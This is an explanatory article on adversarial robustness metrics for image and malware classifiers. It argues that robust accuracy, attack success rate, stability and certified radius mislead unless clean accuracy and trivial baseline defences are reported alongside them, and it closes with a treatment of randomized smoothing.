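# Robust accuracy reported without clean accuracy

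## What clean accuracy and robust accuracy measure

Adversarial robustness is the degree to which a machine learning model keeps giving correct answers when someone alters its inputs to make it fail. Researchers have studied it mostly in image classifiers, which assign each picture one label from a fixed list. Adversarial examples are altered inputs that defeat a model, and a defence is any change to the model or its training meant to make such inputs harder to find. A model can also become hard to fool by responding less to its input altogether, but then it performs badly on unmodified inputs too. Judging a defence therefore requires both clean accuracy, which is how often the model is right on unmodified inputs, and robust accuracy, which is how often it stays right under attack.

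The standard illustration is a photograph of a panda in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014). GoogLeNet, an image classifier, labelled the photograph "panda" with 57.7% confidence. The researchers then computed which direction of change in each pixel would increase the network's error, and moved every pixel by 0.007 in that direction, about the smallest step an 8-bit image can record. GoogLeNet labelled the result "gibbon" with 99.3% confidence, though a person sees no difference between the two pictures.

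Their explanation is that many tiny changes add up. Suppose a model multiplies each of n pixel values by a weight and sums the results. If the weights have average size m, an attacker who shifts every value by ε in the direction of its weight's sign changes the sum by εmn. This change grows with the number of pixels, even though no pixel value moves by more than ε.

### The threat model

A robustness figure means little unless the reader knows what the attacker was allowed to do. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (Carlini, Athalye et al., 2019) calls the attacker's goals, knowledge and capabilities the threat model. An untargeted attack succeeds if the model outputs any wrong label, while a targeted attack succeeds only if the model outputs a label the attacker chose in advance. In some applications, one kind of error matters much more than the other. The owner of a malware filter, for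 example, worries mainly about malicious programs that are classified as harmless.

The main distinction in attackers' knowledge is between white-box attackers, who have the model's parameters and the details of the defence, and black-box attackers, who do not. In *Benchmarking Adversarial Robustness*, Dong, Fu and colleagues (2019) divide black-box attacks into those that use the model's output probabilities, those that use only the predicted label, and those that build adversarial examples against a substitute model and then use them on the real one. Carlini and colleagues advise defenders to assume, as cryptographers do, that the attacker knows how the defence works. A defender may still keep a small, easily replaced secret, such as new random numbers for each input.

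For images, the attacker's capability is usually stated as a perturbation budget ε, the largest change, in a stated norm, that the attacker may make to an input. The ℓ∞ norm is the largest change to any single pixel value, and the ℓ2 norm is the Euclidean length of the whole change. *RobustBench* (Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues, 2020) set up a public leaderboard that fixes the ℓ∞ budget at 8/255 for CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs in ten classes, and at 4/255 for the larger ImageNet pictures. On a colour scale of 0 to 255, a budget of 8/255 lets each value change by up to 8. The budget has to be small enough that the true label stays the same, since otherwise a changed answer might be correct.

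Researchers disagree about these budgets. *Is RobustBench/AutoAttack a suitable Benchmark for Adversarial Robustness?* (2021) calls the leaderboard's standard attack at 8/255 unrealistically strong because even simple detectors catch nearly all of the altered images. Carlini and colleagues concede that norm budgets match real threats poorly, but they expect a model that fails against norm-bounded changes to fail against more realistic ones too. Either way, robust accuracies measured at different budgets are not comparable. Dong and colleagues ran 15 attacks against 16 models and found that the ranking of two defences against the same attack could change with the budget.

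### The metrics

Let f be a classifier, and let the test set contain N inputs x₁, …, x_N with true labels y₁, …, y_N. Let B(x) be the set of all inputs within distance ε of x, and let **1**[·] equal 1 when the statement in brackets is true and 0 otherwise.

Clean accuracy, also called standard or natural accuracy, is the share of unmodified test inputs that the model classifies correctly:

$$C = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \mathbf{1}[f(x_i) = y_i]$$

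Robust accuracy is the share of test inputs that the model classifies correctly under every allowed perturbation:

$$R = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \mathbf{1}[f(x') = y_i \text{ for all } x' \in B(x_i)]$$

Stability is the share of inputs whose predicted label no allowed perturbation changes, whether or not that label is correct:

$$S = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \mathbf{1}[f(x') = f(x_i) \text{ for all } x' \in B(x_i)]$$

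An input counts towards robust accuracy exactly when the model's answer on it is both correct and stable, so R cannot be higher than either C or S.

Attack success rate is the share of attempted attacks that succeed. Dong and colleagues count an untargeted attack only where the model was right to begin with. If A(x) is the altered input that the attack produces from x, and M is the number of test inputs that the model classifies correctly before the attack, then

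$$\mathrm{ASR} = \frac{1}{M}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \mathbf{1}[f(x_i) = y_i \text{ and } f(A(x_i)) \neq y_i]$$

If the attack always finds an adversarial example when one exists, this equals 1 − R/C. It reduces to 1 − R only when clean accuracy is 100%, as *RobustBlack* (2024) points out.

Mean minimum perturbation needs no fixed budget. It is the average distance from a test input to the nearest input that the model gets wrong:

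$$\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \min\{\lVert x' - x_i\rVert : f(x') \neq y_i\}$$

If a paper averages the distance from each input to the nearest misclassified input, an input that the model already misclassifies contributes zero. If the paper instead measures the distance to the nearest change of label, the same input contributes a positive distance and raises the average.

All of these except clean accuracy concern the worst case, which random testing rarely finds. Carlini and colleagues give the example of a system that fails one time in a billion. A million random trials of that system would have just under a 0.1% chance of finding a failure.

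### Estimates from attacks and proofs

Nobody can check every point in B(x) for a large network. Croce and colleagues note that computing exact robust accuracy under a norm budget is NP-hard even for single-layer networks, so no known method stays practical as the problem grows. Researchers instead attack the model and measure the fraction of inputs that survive. This fraction is an upper bound on robust accuracy, because a successful attack proves that an input is not robust, but an input may survive only because the attack was too weak.

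Certified methods give a lower bound on robust accuracy. They prove that no perturbation within some distance of an input (the certified radius) changes the prediction. The lower bound is the share of test inputs that the model classifies correctly and for which the proof covers the whole perturbation budget. It is often loose, particularly for models that weren't trained with certification in mind. The proofs apply only to the inputs tested, not to new ones.

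RobustBench uses AutoAttack to make the upper bound tight. AutoAttack is a sequence of four attacks in which each one runs only on the inputs that the earlier ones failed to break. The bound can still be much too high. In *Neither Adversarial Training Nor Purification*, Habibi, Ziu and colleagues (2026) report 76.63% robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 for a network built from coupled oscillators, using a version of AutoAttack meant for models with random components. They also tested the network on adversarial examples built against an ordinary network, without any access to the oscillator network, and its accuracy fell to 70.59%. This attack lowered accuracy more despite using less information about the network, so 76.63% cannot be the worst case. They also warn that stronger attacks may lower the figure further.

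### Why robust accuracy cannot exceed clean accuracy

A perturbation of size zero is within any budget, so B(x) includes the unmodified input x. A model that gets x wrong therefore also fails the robustness test on x, so robust accuracy R can't exceed clean accuracy C (R ≤ C) for any model or budget. The two are equal at ε = 0. Raising ε only adds points to B(x), so robust accuracy can only fall or stay level as the budget grows. The leading entries on the 2021 CIFAR-10 leaderboard had clean and robust accuracies of 92.23% and 66.56%, 91.10% and 65.87%, and 88.50% and 64.58%.

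If a published robust accuracy is higher than the clean accuracy for the same model, that points to a fault in the measurement. One possible source is scoring the model only on the single altered image that the attack returns, because the model sometimes mislabels the original and, by luck, labels the altered version correctly. *The Impact of Scaling Training Data on Adversarial Robustness* (2025) gives an idea of how common this is. Across 36 models and 19 attacks, an approximation that could not account for such lucky corrections was on average 3.09 percentage points below the actual attack success rate. The remedy is to count an input as correct only if the model also classifies the original correctly.

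### Two models with the same robust accuracy

The inequality makes robust accuracy a lower bound on clean accuracy, but clean accuracy can be much higher. For example, two hypothetical models, A and B, could both have 60% robust accuracy, while A has 62% clean accuracy and B has 90%.

| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Clean accuracy | 62% | 90% |
| Robust accuracy | 60% | 60% |
| Attack success rate | 3.2% | 33.3% |
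| Stability | 60% to 98% | 60% to 70% |

Out of 1,000 unmodified inputs, model A gets 380 wrong and model B gets 100 wrong. If an ideal attacker alters every input, both get 400 wrong, so a reader who has only the robust accuracy would call the two models equal. If the attacker instead alters a random share p of the inputs, accuracy is (1 − p)C + pR, where C is clean accuracy and R is robust accuracy. B is then more accurate than A at every p below 1. With one input in a hundred under attack, B is right 89.7% of the time and A about 62%.

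Attack success rate is misleading here. The attacker can spoil only 20 of A's 620 correct answers but 300 of B's 900, so A's rate is about a tenth of B's and A looks better. Stability can mislead in the same way, because it also counts wrong answers that no perturbation changes, and A may have up to 380 of them.

The same reversal occurs in real results. Habibi and colleagues list several versions of their network, including one with 84.68% clean and 69.56% robust accuracy and a briefly trained one with 53.56% and 46.54%. The first version is more accurate on both measures, by 31 and 23 points, yet its attack success rate, calculated as 1 − R/C, is higher, at about 18% compared with 13%. The paper's abstract reports the headline robust accuracy of 76.63% without the corresponding clean accuracy of 86.81%.

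How much a loss of clean accuracy matters depends on how the model is used. Carlini and colleagues think any drop may be unacceptable where attacks are rare and errors under attack do little harm.

### Whether the model must be right before the attack

*SoundBreak* (2026), on attacks through the audio channel of models that also take in video and text, measures attack success rate only on inputs that the model initially got right, so that the model's ordinary errors do not inflate the score. *RobustBlack* also uses this restricted rate, and prefers it to robust accuracy because robust accuracy mixes initial performance with resistance to attack. The restricted rate is a sound choice for comparing attacks on one model, but in comparisons of defences it leaves out the clean accuracy that a bad defence loses.

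Usage varies all the same. Carlini and colleagues recorded in 2019 that papers often require a correct classification of the original input, but that some accept any altered input whose label differs from the original prediction. Diochnos, Mahloujifar and Mahmoody (2018), in *Adversarial Risk and Robustness*, had already sorted the definitions by what the prediction on the altered input has to differ from:

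- the prediction on the original input ("prediction change"), which corresponds to stability;
- the true label of the original input ("corrupted instance"), which corresponds to robust accuracy;
- the true label of the altered input ("error region"), which, as *Statistically Robust Neural Network Classification* (2019) observes, researchers usually cannot measure, because nobody has labelled the altered inputs.

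With a perturbation budget of zero, error-region risk is the model's ordinary error rate, and prediction-change risk is zero for every model, however inaccurate, because the input hasn't changed.

In *The Role of Input Dimensionality in the Emergence and Targeted Control* (2026), Malekzadeh Goradel, Pancino and colleagues treat the three definitions as nearly equivalent in practice when perturbations are small and the classifier is highly accurate. A defence that has lost clean accuracy doesn't meet the second condition. At 62% clean accuracy, stability can exceed robust accuracy by as much as 38 points. *The Curse of Concentration in Robust Learning* (2018) applies its prediction-change measure of distance only to non-constant classifiers, because no perturbation changes the label that a constant classifier gives.

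A model that ignores its input gives the same answer every time. If an attack succeeds only by changing a prediction, or by turning a correct answer into a wrong one, it always fails against this model, which then appears perfectly robust. If errors on unmodified inputs also count, the model's score drops to the share of inputs it happens to label correctly.

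## Scoring the trivial defences first

Two trivial defences are the constant classifier, which gives every input the same label, and a system that rejects every input, so it never gives a wrong label. Both are useless, which makes them good controls. Before relying on a robustness figure, a reader can work out what both would score on the same metric. If either scores as well as the proposed defence, that metric alone cannot show that the defence works.

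Scoring the two trivial defences doesn't require an experiment. Suppose a test set has ten classes of equal size. The table compares the defences with the earlier model B, which has 90% clean and 60% robust accuracy and never rejects an input. Here, a rejected input counts as neither a correct classification nor a wrong label.

| Metric | Constant classifier | Rejects every input | 90% clean, 60% robust |
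|---|---|---|---|
| Clean accuracy | 10% | 0% | 90% |
| Robust accuracy | 10% | 0% | 60% |
| Gap between the two accuracies | 0 points | 0 points | 30 points |
| Stability | 100% | 100% | 60% to 70% |
| Attack success rate on correctly classified inputs | 0% | undefined | 33.3% |
| Wrong labels under attack, as a share of all inputs | 90% | 0% | 40% |
| Mean minimum perturbation that changes the output | infinite | infinite | finite |

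The constant classifier is correct only on the class it always predicts, and no attack can make those answers wrong. Its minimum perturbation is infinite because no altered input gets a different label. The distance to the nearest misclassified input is zero for nine tenths of inputs and infinite for the rest, so its median is zero but its mean is still infinite. The average certified radius is unbounded for the same reason.

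The system that rejects everything has no correctly classified inputs, so its attack success rate is zero divided by zero. Evaluation code that replaces this undefined value with zero would print a perfect score.

### Which metrics need a companion number

In the table, the constant classifier beats model B on the gap, stability, attack success rate and minimum perturbation. Each of these should be reported with clean accuracy, and how much a reader can then work out depends on the metric. Below, C is clean accuracy, R is robust accuracy and S is stability.

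- **Gap:** R is C minus the gap.
- **Attack success rate (ASR):** R = C × (1 − ASR) for an ideal attack. For model B this is 0.9 × 2/3 = 0.6.
- **Stability:** R lies between C + S − 1 and the smaller of C and S. A model with 90% clean accuracy and 70% stability has a robust accuracy somewhere between 60% and 70%.
- **Minimum perturbation:** clean accuracy shows whether the model works at all, but R at a given budget also depends on how the distances are spread around their mean.

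A paper that reports the share of wrong labels under attack should also report the share of clean inputs that the defence rejects, or else clean accuracy with rejections counted as errors.

Neither trivial defence scores well on robust accuracy in this example, but that depends on the balance of the classes. A constant classifier has an accuracy equal to the share of the class it always predicts. If 95% of the files that reach a malware filter are harmless, a filter that labels every file harmless has 95% clean accuracy and 95% robust accuracy. A single accuracy is a poor summary for data like this, so a report should instead give the share of malicious files that the filter catches and the share of harmless files that it flags.

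### Adversarial training can collapse to one class

Nobody has to build a constant classifier on purpose, because ordinary training methods can produce one. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, studied adversarial training, which trains a network on altered inputs instead of the originals. They framed it as a search for parameters θ that make the worst-case loss as small as possible:

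$$\min_{\theta}\; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\left[\max_{\lVert\delta\rVert_\infty \le \varepsilon} L(\theta, x+\delta, y)\right]$$

Here L is the loss, which grows as the network gives the true label y less probability, and δ is the perturbation. They approximated the inner maximum with projected gradient descent (PGD), an attack that starts at a random point within the budget and takes many small steps that increase the loss. If a step goes outside the budget, the attack moves back to the nearest allowed point.

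Their experiments on network capacity used MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, with a budget of 0.3 on a pixel scale from 0 to 1. The smallest network had two convolutional layers with 2 and 4 filters and a hidden layer of 64 units, and the researchers then repeatedly doubled its size. Small networks trained against PGD learned nothing meaningful and predicted one fixed class for every image. The same networks could become accurate classifiers when trained on unmodified images.

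The ten digits are about equally common in MNIST, so a network that always predicts the same digit is right roughly 10% of the time, with or without an attack. A much larger network, with 32 and 64 filters and a layer of 1,024 units, did not collapse in this way. After training against PGD, it correctly classified 98.8% of unmodified test images and 89.3% under the strongest attack in the paper.

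Mądry and colleagues attribute the collapse to capacity. A boundary that keeps a whole region around each image on the correct side is more complicated than one that only separates the images themselves, and a small network may be unable to represent it. If so, the network gets a lower loss by ignoring its input than by trying to classify it. The usual loss, cross-entropy, is −ln p, where p is the probability the network gives to the true label. A network that always gives each of ten classes a probability of 0.1 has a loss of ln 10, or about 2.30, on every input, however it is perturbed.

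A much better network might, under attack, give the true label a probability of 0.9 on half the inputs and 0.01 on the other half. Its average loss would be (0.105 + 4.605)/2, or about 2.36. This network has 50% robust accuracy and at least 50% clean accuracy, yet its training loss is higher than that of a network that has learned nothing. Confident mistakes raise the loss so much that a small network can lower its loss by giving every input the same prediction.

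The experiment does not rule out a second explanation, that a good small network exists but training fails to find it. In either case, the warning sign is an adversarial training loss that settles near ln K for K balanced classes, together with clean accuracy near 1/K.

Mądry and colleagues also trained networks against the single-step attack behind the panda example. At large budgets, these networks learned to recognise the narrow set of altered images that the attack produces, but they did badly on unmodified images and had no resistance to PGD. An evaluation that used only the single-step attack would have missed the lack of robustness, although the poor clean accuracy would still have shown a problem.

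### Rankings by distortion

Ordinary classifiers can also look robust on a metric that leaves out accuracy. In *Is Robustness the Cost of Accuracy?*, Su, Zhang and colleagues (2018) compared 18 ImageNet models by distortion, the size of the smallest change they could find that made a model output a randomly chosen wrong label. The models ranged from older networks such as AlexNet (2012), with 56.9% clean accuracy, to NASNet (2017), with 82.7%. Each model was tested on the same 1,000 images, minus those it misclassified. The attacks succeeded nearly every time, so the models differed in distortion rather than in success rate.

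Lower accuracy went with higher apparent robustness among the models at the front of the ranking. AlexNet needed the largest perturbations, and NASNet, the most accurate model, was among the easiest to fool. For six of the models, Su and colleagues fitted the line

$$d = 0.029\,\ln(1-a) + 0.062$$

where a is clean accuracy and d is the average ℓ∞ distortion. The line gives 0.038 at AlexNet's accuracy and 0.011 at NASNet's. Each halving of the error rate lowers the distortion by about 0.02.

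This line is weaker evidence of a trade-off than it seems. Su and colleagues fitted it only to models on the Pareto frontier, meaning models that no other model beat on both accuracy and distortion. Distortion has to fall as accuracy rises along any such frontier, since otherwise one model would beat another on both. The fit therefore describes how steep the frontier is, but cannot show that a less accurate model will be more robust. For example, MobileNet-0.50-160, a small network designed for phones, has 59.1% clean accuracy, close to AlexNet's, but was one of the most vulnerable of the 18 models on every measure.

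Leaving out misclassified images also means that each model is tested on a different set, and AlexNet's might contain only the easy ones. Su and colleagues repeated the comparison on the 327 images that all 18 models classified correctly and found the same pattern, so an easier set of images is unlikely to explain AlexNet's lead.

The exclusion was meant to avoid trivial cases, and it does remove images that need no perturbation, but a constant classifier would still win. With 1,000 balanced classes, about one image in a thousand would remain for that classifier after the exclusion, and no perturbation of those images would produce the target label. A ranking by distortion therefore needs an accuracy column, which would show that AlexNet classifies about 258 fewer images per 1,000 correctly than NASNet.

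In the same experiments, attack success rate also misleads for a different reason. One attack's confidence setting requires the target label's raw score to exceed every other score by a fixed margin. With the margin at 40, the attack almost never succeeded against MobileNet-0.50-160, even though very small perturbations were enough to change the network's predicted label. Networks differ in how widely their raw scores spread, so a fixed margin is harder to reach on some for reasons unrelated to robustness. A success rate near zero is therefore a reason to check what the attack had to achieve.

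### Raising the budget until every attack succeeds

Carlini and colleagues recommend plotting accuracy and attack success rate against the perturbation budget, extending the plot until attack success reaches 100%. With an unlimited budget, an attacker can replace a picture of a cat with a picture of a dog. Any classifier that can tell the two apart will change its answer, so an attack that still fails is probably faulty.

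A constant classifier fails this test at every budget because its attack success rate stays at zero. A flat curve can therefore mean either that the attack does not work or that the model's output does not depend on its input. If clean accuracy is well above the constant classifier's score, the output does depend on the input, and a working attack with a large enough budget would find a change that alters the label. If clean accuracy is close to the constant classifier's score, the model has probably collapsed.

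A related check in the same paper is that accuracy should fall to the level of random guessing at high distortion. The constant classifier passes this check because its accuracy is at that level from the start. It fails only the requirement that accuracy eventually reach zero.

Some budgets are so large that the constant classifier is the best possible defence. If pixel values run from 0 to 1, an ℓ∞ budget of 0.5 lets an attacker turn every picture into the same uniform grey. A classifier has to give that grey picture a single label, which can be correct for at most one class. With ten balanced classes, no classifier can have more than 10% robust accuracy, which the constant classifier achieves. Mądry and colleagues used the grey picture to question an earlier paper that reported 70% accuracy at a budget of 0.7 after testing only a single-step attack.

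A constant classifier can overtake real models on robust accuracy long before that point. In *Geometry Is Not Robustness*, Durgule (2026) trained a small network in three ways on Fashion-MNIST, a set of clothing pictures in ten balanced classes, and attacked each version with 20 steps of PGD from three random starts. The last row of the table below, which is not from the paper, gives the score any constant classifier would get on the same test set.

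| Model | No attack | ε = 0.1 | ε = 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 91.6% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Adversarial training at ε = 0.1 | 86.0% | 73.0% | 8.4% |
| Adversarial training at ε = 0.2 | 84.4% | 75.3% | 68.2% |
| Constant classifier | 10.0% | 10.0% | 10.0% |

At a budget of 0.2, the constant classifier comes second out of four. It beats the network trained against a smaller budget and the ordinary network, which is right on more than nine out of ten unmodified images. A comparison of robust accuracy at a single budget can thus favour a trivial defence, a problem that is obvious from the no-attack column. The results come from one small architecture and one type of attack, so the real networks' robust accuracies may be even lower.

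### Defences that may reject inputs

Some defences add a detector that rejects suspicious inputs instead of classifying them. The detector scores each input and rejects those that score above a threshold. Lowering the threshold catches more adversarial inputs but also rejects more clean ones. A receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve shows this trade-off, with one point for each threshold. The horizontal axis is the false positive rate, which is the share of clean inputs that the detector rejects, and the vertical axis is the true positive rate, which is the share of adversarial inputs that it rejects.

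Both ends of the curve are trivial defences. A detector that rejects nothing sits at 0% on both axes, and one that rejects everything sits at 100% on both. Rejecting inputs at random gives points on the diagonal between them, so a detector is useful only if its curve rises above that line. A claim that a detector catches 99% of attacks is incomplete without the share of clean inputs it rejects, because a detector that rejects everything catches 100% of attacks.

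For a worked example, take the model with 90% clean and 60% robust accuracy and add a detector. Suppose that at the chosen threshold it rejects 5% of clean inputs and 80% of attacked ones, and that it rejects inputs at the same rate whether or not the model would have labelled them correctly. The outcomes for 1,000 clean and 1,000 attacked inputs are then:

| | Correct label | Wrong label | Rejected |
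|---|---|---|---|
| Clean, no detector | 900 | 100 | 0 |
| Clean, with detector | 855 | 95 | 50 |
| Attacked, no detector | 600 | 400 | 0 |
| Attacked, with detector | 120 | 80 | 800 |

The detector cuts wrong labels under attack from 40% to 8%, but lowers clean accuracy from 90% to 85.5%. A paper that measured clean accuracy only on the inputs the system answers would still report 90%, because the system labels 855 of those 950 inputs correctly.

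Robust accuracy is 92% if a rejected attack counts as a success for the defence, but 12% if only a correct label counts. The right count depends on the attacker's goal. An attacker trying to get malware past a filter gains nothing from a rejection, but one trying to stop a system from working gains a great deal, because 880 of the 1,000 attacked inputs now get no correct answer, up from 400.

How much a 5% false positive rate matters also depends on how common attacks are. If one input in a hundred is an attack, out of 10,000 inputs the detector rejects 80 of the 100 attacks and 495 of the 9,900 clean inputs, so about six out of seven rejections are mistakes.

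Carlini and colleagues recommend an ROC curve for any defence that can abstain. An attacker who knows about the detector will look for inputs that fool the classifier and also score below the detector's threshold, so the 80% in the example would mean little if it came from attacks that ignored the detector. They also note that in some applications a system may refuse adversarial inputs but must still classify inputs with ordinary noise, so the clean test set should include some noisy examples.

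Detectors are easiest to compare at a fixed false positive rate. *Yes, Machine Learning Can Be More Secure!* (2017), a study of Android malware detection, measured performance without an attack as the detection rate at a 1% false positive rate. A defence that flags everything exceeds that limit, and one that flags 1% of files at random meets it but catches only 1% of the malware.

A model can detect every malware sample in a test and still wrongly flag many harmless files. Elastic's *Machine Learning Static Evasion Competition* asked entrants to modify malware so that three models would miss it. The organisers had set each model's threshold so that it caught every malware sample in the contest before modification. At these thresholds, a model called EMBER flagged fewer than 5 in 1,000 harmless files, while the two deep learning models flagged more than half. Elastic stated that none of the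 models was ready for production use.

### Contest rules on clean performance

Contest organisers have to rule out trivial defences in advance, because one could otherwise win. *Unrestricted Adversarial Examples* (Brown, Carlini and colleagues, 2018) proposed a contest in which a model must answer "bird" or "bicycle" or abstain. Attackers may submit any image, as long as every human judge agrees on what it shows. A single confident mistake on such an image breaks the defence, but abstaining is not penalised. The first defence to survive for 90 days wins half the prize money.

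Under those rules alone, a model that always abstains would win. The organisers therefore added a private eligibility set of clean images, on which a model may abstain at most 20% of the time. The main text of the proposal requires 80% accuracy on this set. The more detailed rules require perfect accuracy on 80% of it, which would also rule out wrong answers on the images the model classifies. Either version excludes both trivial defences. Always abstaining scores 0%. Always answering "bird" scores about 50% if the two classes are balanced, and any photograph of a bicycle would also defeat it in the contest.

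A model could still satisfy the rule by answering only on photographs that closely resemble the eligibility set and abstaining on everything else, including clear photographs taken in an unusual style. Brown and colleagues reserved the right to run extra tests against overfitting to the private images, but the minimum coverage applies only to images like those in the eligibility set.

Microsoft's *Machine Learning Security Evasion Competition 2020 Invites Researchers to Defend and Attack* (2020) announced that defences would have to detect real malware "at moderate false-positive rates", a condition that covers both kinds of error. *Against All Odds* (2020), by the winning team, describes a system that combined several classification models with a stateful defence, which takes earlier queries into account. The system resisted a variety of attacks from independent attackers.

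To rule out trivial defences, a contest needs both a limit on false positives and a minimum detection rate. Suppose it lets a filter flag at most 1% of harmless files and requires it to detect at least 90% of malicious ones. A filter that flags every file meets only the detection requirement, and one that flags no files meets only the false positive requirement.

However, if a 1% limit on flagging harmless files only decides who may enter, a defence that flags 0.1% of them gets no more credit than one that flags 1%, so contestants have a reason to use the whole allowance. Other contests include clean performance in the score. In a 2020 contest on backdoors, which are hidden triggers that an attacker plants in a model during training, NYU (2020) listed accuracy on clean data among the judging criteria, along with the success rate of the backdoor attack.

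AI Village's *AI Cyber League* applies the same idea to chat moderation. Each defending team runs a service that must block rule-breaking messages from opposing teams and let harmless ones through, and the contest penalises teams for false positives. The vast majority of messages are harmless, so a service that blocks everything would be wrong most of the time.

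## Choosing the noise level in randomized smoothing

Randomized smoothing is a way to prove that a classifier's prediction stays the same under small perturbations. It adds random noise to many copies of an input and takes a majority vote over the classifier's labels for them. The user chooses the noise level. Stronger noise allows a larger certified radius, which is the perturbation size up to which the prediction is guaranteed not to change. But it also hides the input's content, and with enough noise the vote can be the same for every input. A certified radius therefore means little without the noise level and the clean accuracy at that level.

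*Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing* (Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter, 2019) proved the version of the guarantee that most later work uses. This version covers perturbations measured in the ℓ2 norm.

### From votes to a certified radius

Smoothing starts with a base classifier f, usually a neural network. For an input x, it has three steps:

1. Make many copies of x and add independent Gaussian noise to every pixel value. The noise level σ is the standard deviation of this noise, on a pixel scale from 0 to 1.
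2. Run f on every copy and count how often each label comes up.
3. Return the label with the most votes.

The smoothed classifier g is the result of this vote with an unlimited number of copies:

$$g(x) = \arg\max_c \Pr[f(x+\eta) = c], \qquad \eta \sim \mathcal{N}(0, \sigma^2 I)$$

Let p_A be the probability of the winning label. If p_A is above 1/2, no perturbation shorter than R changes the label that g returns, where

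$$R = \sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(p_A)$$

Here Φ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution and Φ⁻¹ is its inverse. For example, Φ⁻¹(0.5) is 0, Φ⁻¹(0.84) is about 1 and Φ⁻¹(0.977) is about 2.

Nobody can calculate p_A exactly for a large network, so Cohen and colleagues estimate it. They use 100 noisy copies to guess the winning label, then count its votes among N = 100,000 fresh copies. From the count they compute a lower confidence bound on p_A, with at most an α = 0.001 probability of being too high, and put it into the formula. If the bound is 1/2 or less, the procedure abstains.

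Suppose σ is 0.5 and f labels 95,000 of the 100,000 copies "cat". The vote share is 0.95 and the lower bound is about 0.948. Since Φ⁻¹(0.948) is about 1.63, the certified radius is 0.5 × 1.63, or about 0.81. Within that radius, an attacker could change a single pixel value by 0.81, or all 3,072 values of a CIFAR-10 picture by just under 4 steps on the 0 to 255 scale.

Doubling σ to 1.0 would double the radius if the votes stayed the same, but they usually change because f has to recognise the cat through heavier noise. If f classified only 70,000 copies as "cat", the bound would be about 0.696 and the radius about 0.51, smaller than before. In this example, the extra noise increases the radius only if the bound stays above 0.79.

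Certified accuracy at radius r is the share of test inputs that the smoothed classifier g labels correctly with a certified radius of at least r. At r = 0, it is g's clean accuracy, with abstentions counted as errors.

Certification with 100,000 copies took Cohen and colleagues 15 seconds per CIFAR-10 picture and 110 seconds per ImageNet picture. Prediction alone needs fewer copies. With 100 copies and σ = 0.25, an ImageNet prediction took 0.15 seconds, but the procedure abstained on 12% of pictures, compared with 1% when it used 10,000 copies. An attacker can also force many abstentions by pushing the vote close to a tie without leaving the certified radius, because the proof rules out only wrong labels there.

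### Why the formula holds

Suppose there are two classes, A and B, and the only known fact about the base classifier f is that it labels a noisy copy of x as A with probability p_A. When an attacker shifts the input by δ, the center of the noise distribution also shifts by δ. The proof finds the classifier that matches p_A at x and has the lowest probability of returning A after the shift.

Moving the centre of the noise makes points that lie further along δ more likely and points on the other side less likely. The worst f therefore gives label A to the points that lose the most probability. These form a half-space, the region on one side of a flat boundary at right angles to δ. For the probability of A at x to equal p_A, the boundary must lie σΦ⁻¹(p_A) from x in the direction of δ. After the move it is only σΦ⁻¹(p_A) − ‖δ‖ away, so the probability of A is

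$$\Phi\!\left(\Phi^{-1}(p_A) - \frac{\lVert\delta\rVert}{\sigma}\right)$$

This is above 1/2 exactly when ‖δ‖ is below σΦ⁻¹(p_A). With more than two classes, Cohen and colleagues prove a radius of (σ/2)(Φ⁻¹(p_A) − Φ⁻¹(p_B)), where p_B is the probability of the runner-up. Their estimation procedure sets p_B to 1 − p_A, the largest value it could have, which reduces the radius to σΦ⁻¹(p_A) again.

Nobody can prove a radius larger than R from the class probabilities alone, because the half-space classifier changes its prediction just beyond R. Real networks are seldom that unfavourable, so their true radius may be larger.

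### The number of samples limits the radius

The formula allows any radius as p_A approaches 1, but a finite sample cannot show that p_A equals 1. If all N copies get the same label, the lower bound is the value of p for which such a unanimous vote would have probability α. Solving pᴺ = α gives p = α^(1/N), so the largest radius the procedure can certify is

$$R_{\max} = \sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(\alpha^{1/N})$$

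With N = 100,000 and α = 0.001, the bound is 0.99993 and the certified radius is 3.81σ. Even a constant base classifier, whose true radius is infinite, cannot be certified beyond this radius.

| Noisy copies N | Largest certified radius |
|---|---|
| 1,000 | 2.46σ |
| 10,000 | 3.20σ |
| 100,000 | 3.81σ |
| 1,000,000 | 4.35σ |

At the bottom of the table, ten times as much computation increases the largest certifiable radius by about half a σ. At σ = 0.25, a radius of 3.0 is 12σ, and certifying it would take about 4 × 10³³ copies. With 100,000 copies, certifying a radius of 3.0 requires a σ of at least 0.79, and a higher one if f makes any mistakes on the noisy copies.

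### What the noise costs in accuracy

A base classifier trained only on clean pictures does badly on noisy ones, so Cohen and colleagues trained theirs on pictures with added noise of the same σ. *Average Certified Radius is a Poor Metric for Randomized Smoothing* (Sun, Mao and colleagues, 2025) gives results for this plain Gaussian training at three noise levels. The last column below applies the 3.81σ limit.

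| Data set | σ | Clean accuracy | Certified at 0.5 | At 1.0 | At 1.5 | At 2.0 | Largest radius |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 0.25 | 81.3% | 50.0% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0.95 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.5 | 68.7% | 45.7% | 23.7% | 9.4% | 0% | 1.91 |
| CIFAR-10 | 1.0 | 51.5% | 36.5% | 23.8% | 13.1% | 6.0% | 3.81 |
| ImageNet | 0.25 | 66.7% | 49.4% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0.95 |
| ImageNet | 0.5 | 57.2% | 45.8% | 37.2% | 28.6% | 0% | 1.91 |
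| ImageNet | 1.0 | 43.6% | 37.8% | 32.6% | 26.0% | 19.4% | 3.81 |

Raising σ from 0.25 to 1.0 lowers clean accuracy by about 30 points on CIFAR-10 and 23 on ImageNet. It also lets the classifier certify some images at radii that are impossible with lower noise, though only 6% of CIFAR-10 images are both correctly classified and certified at radius 2.0.

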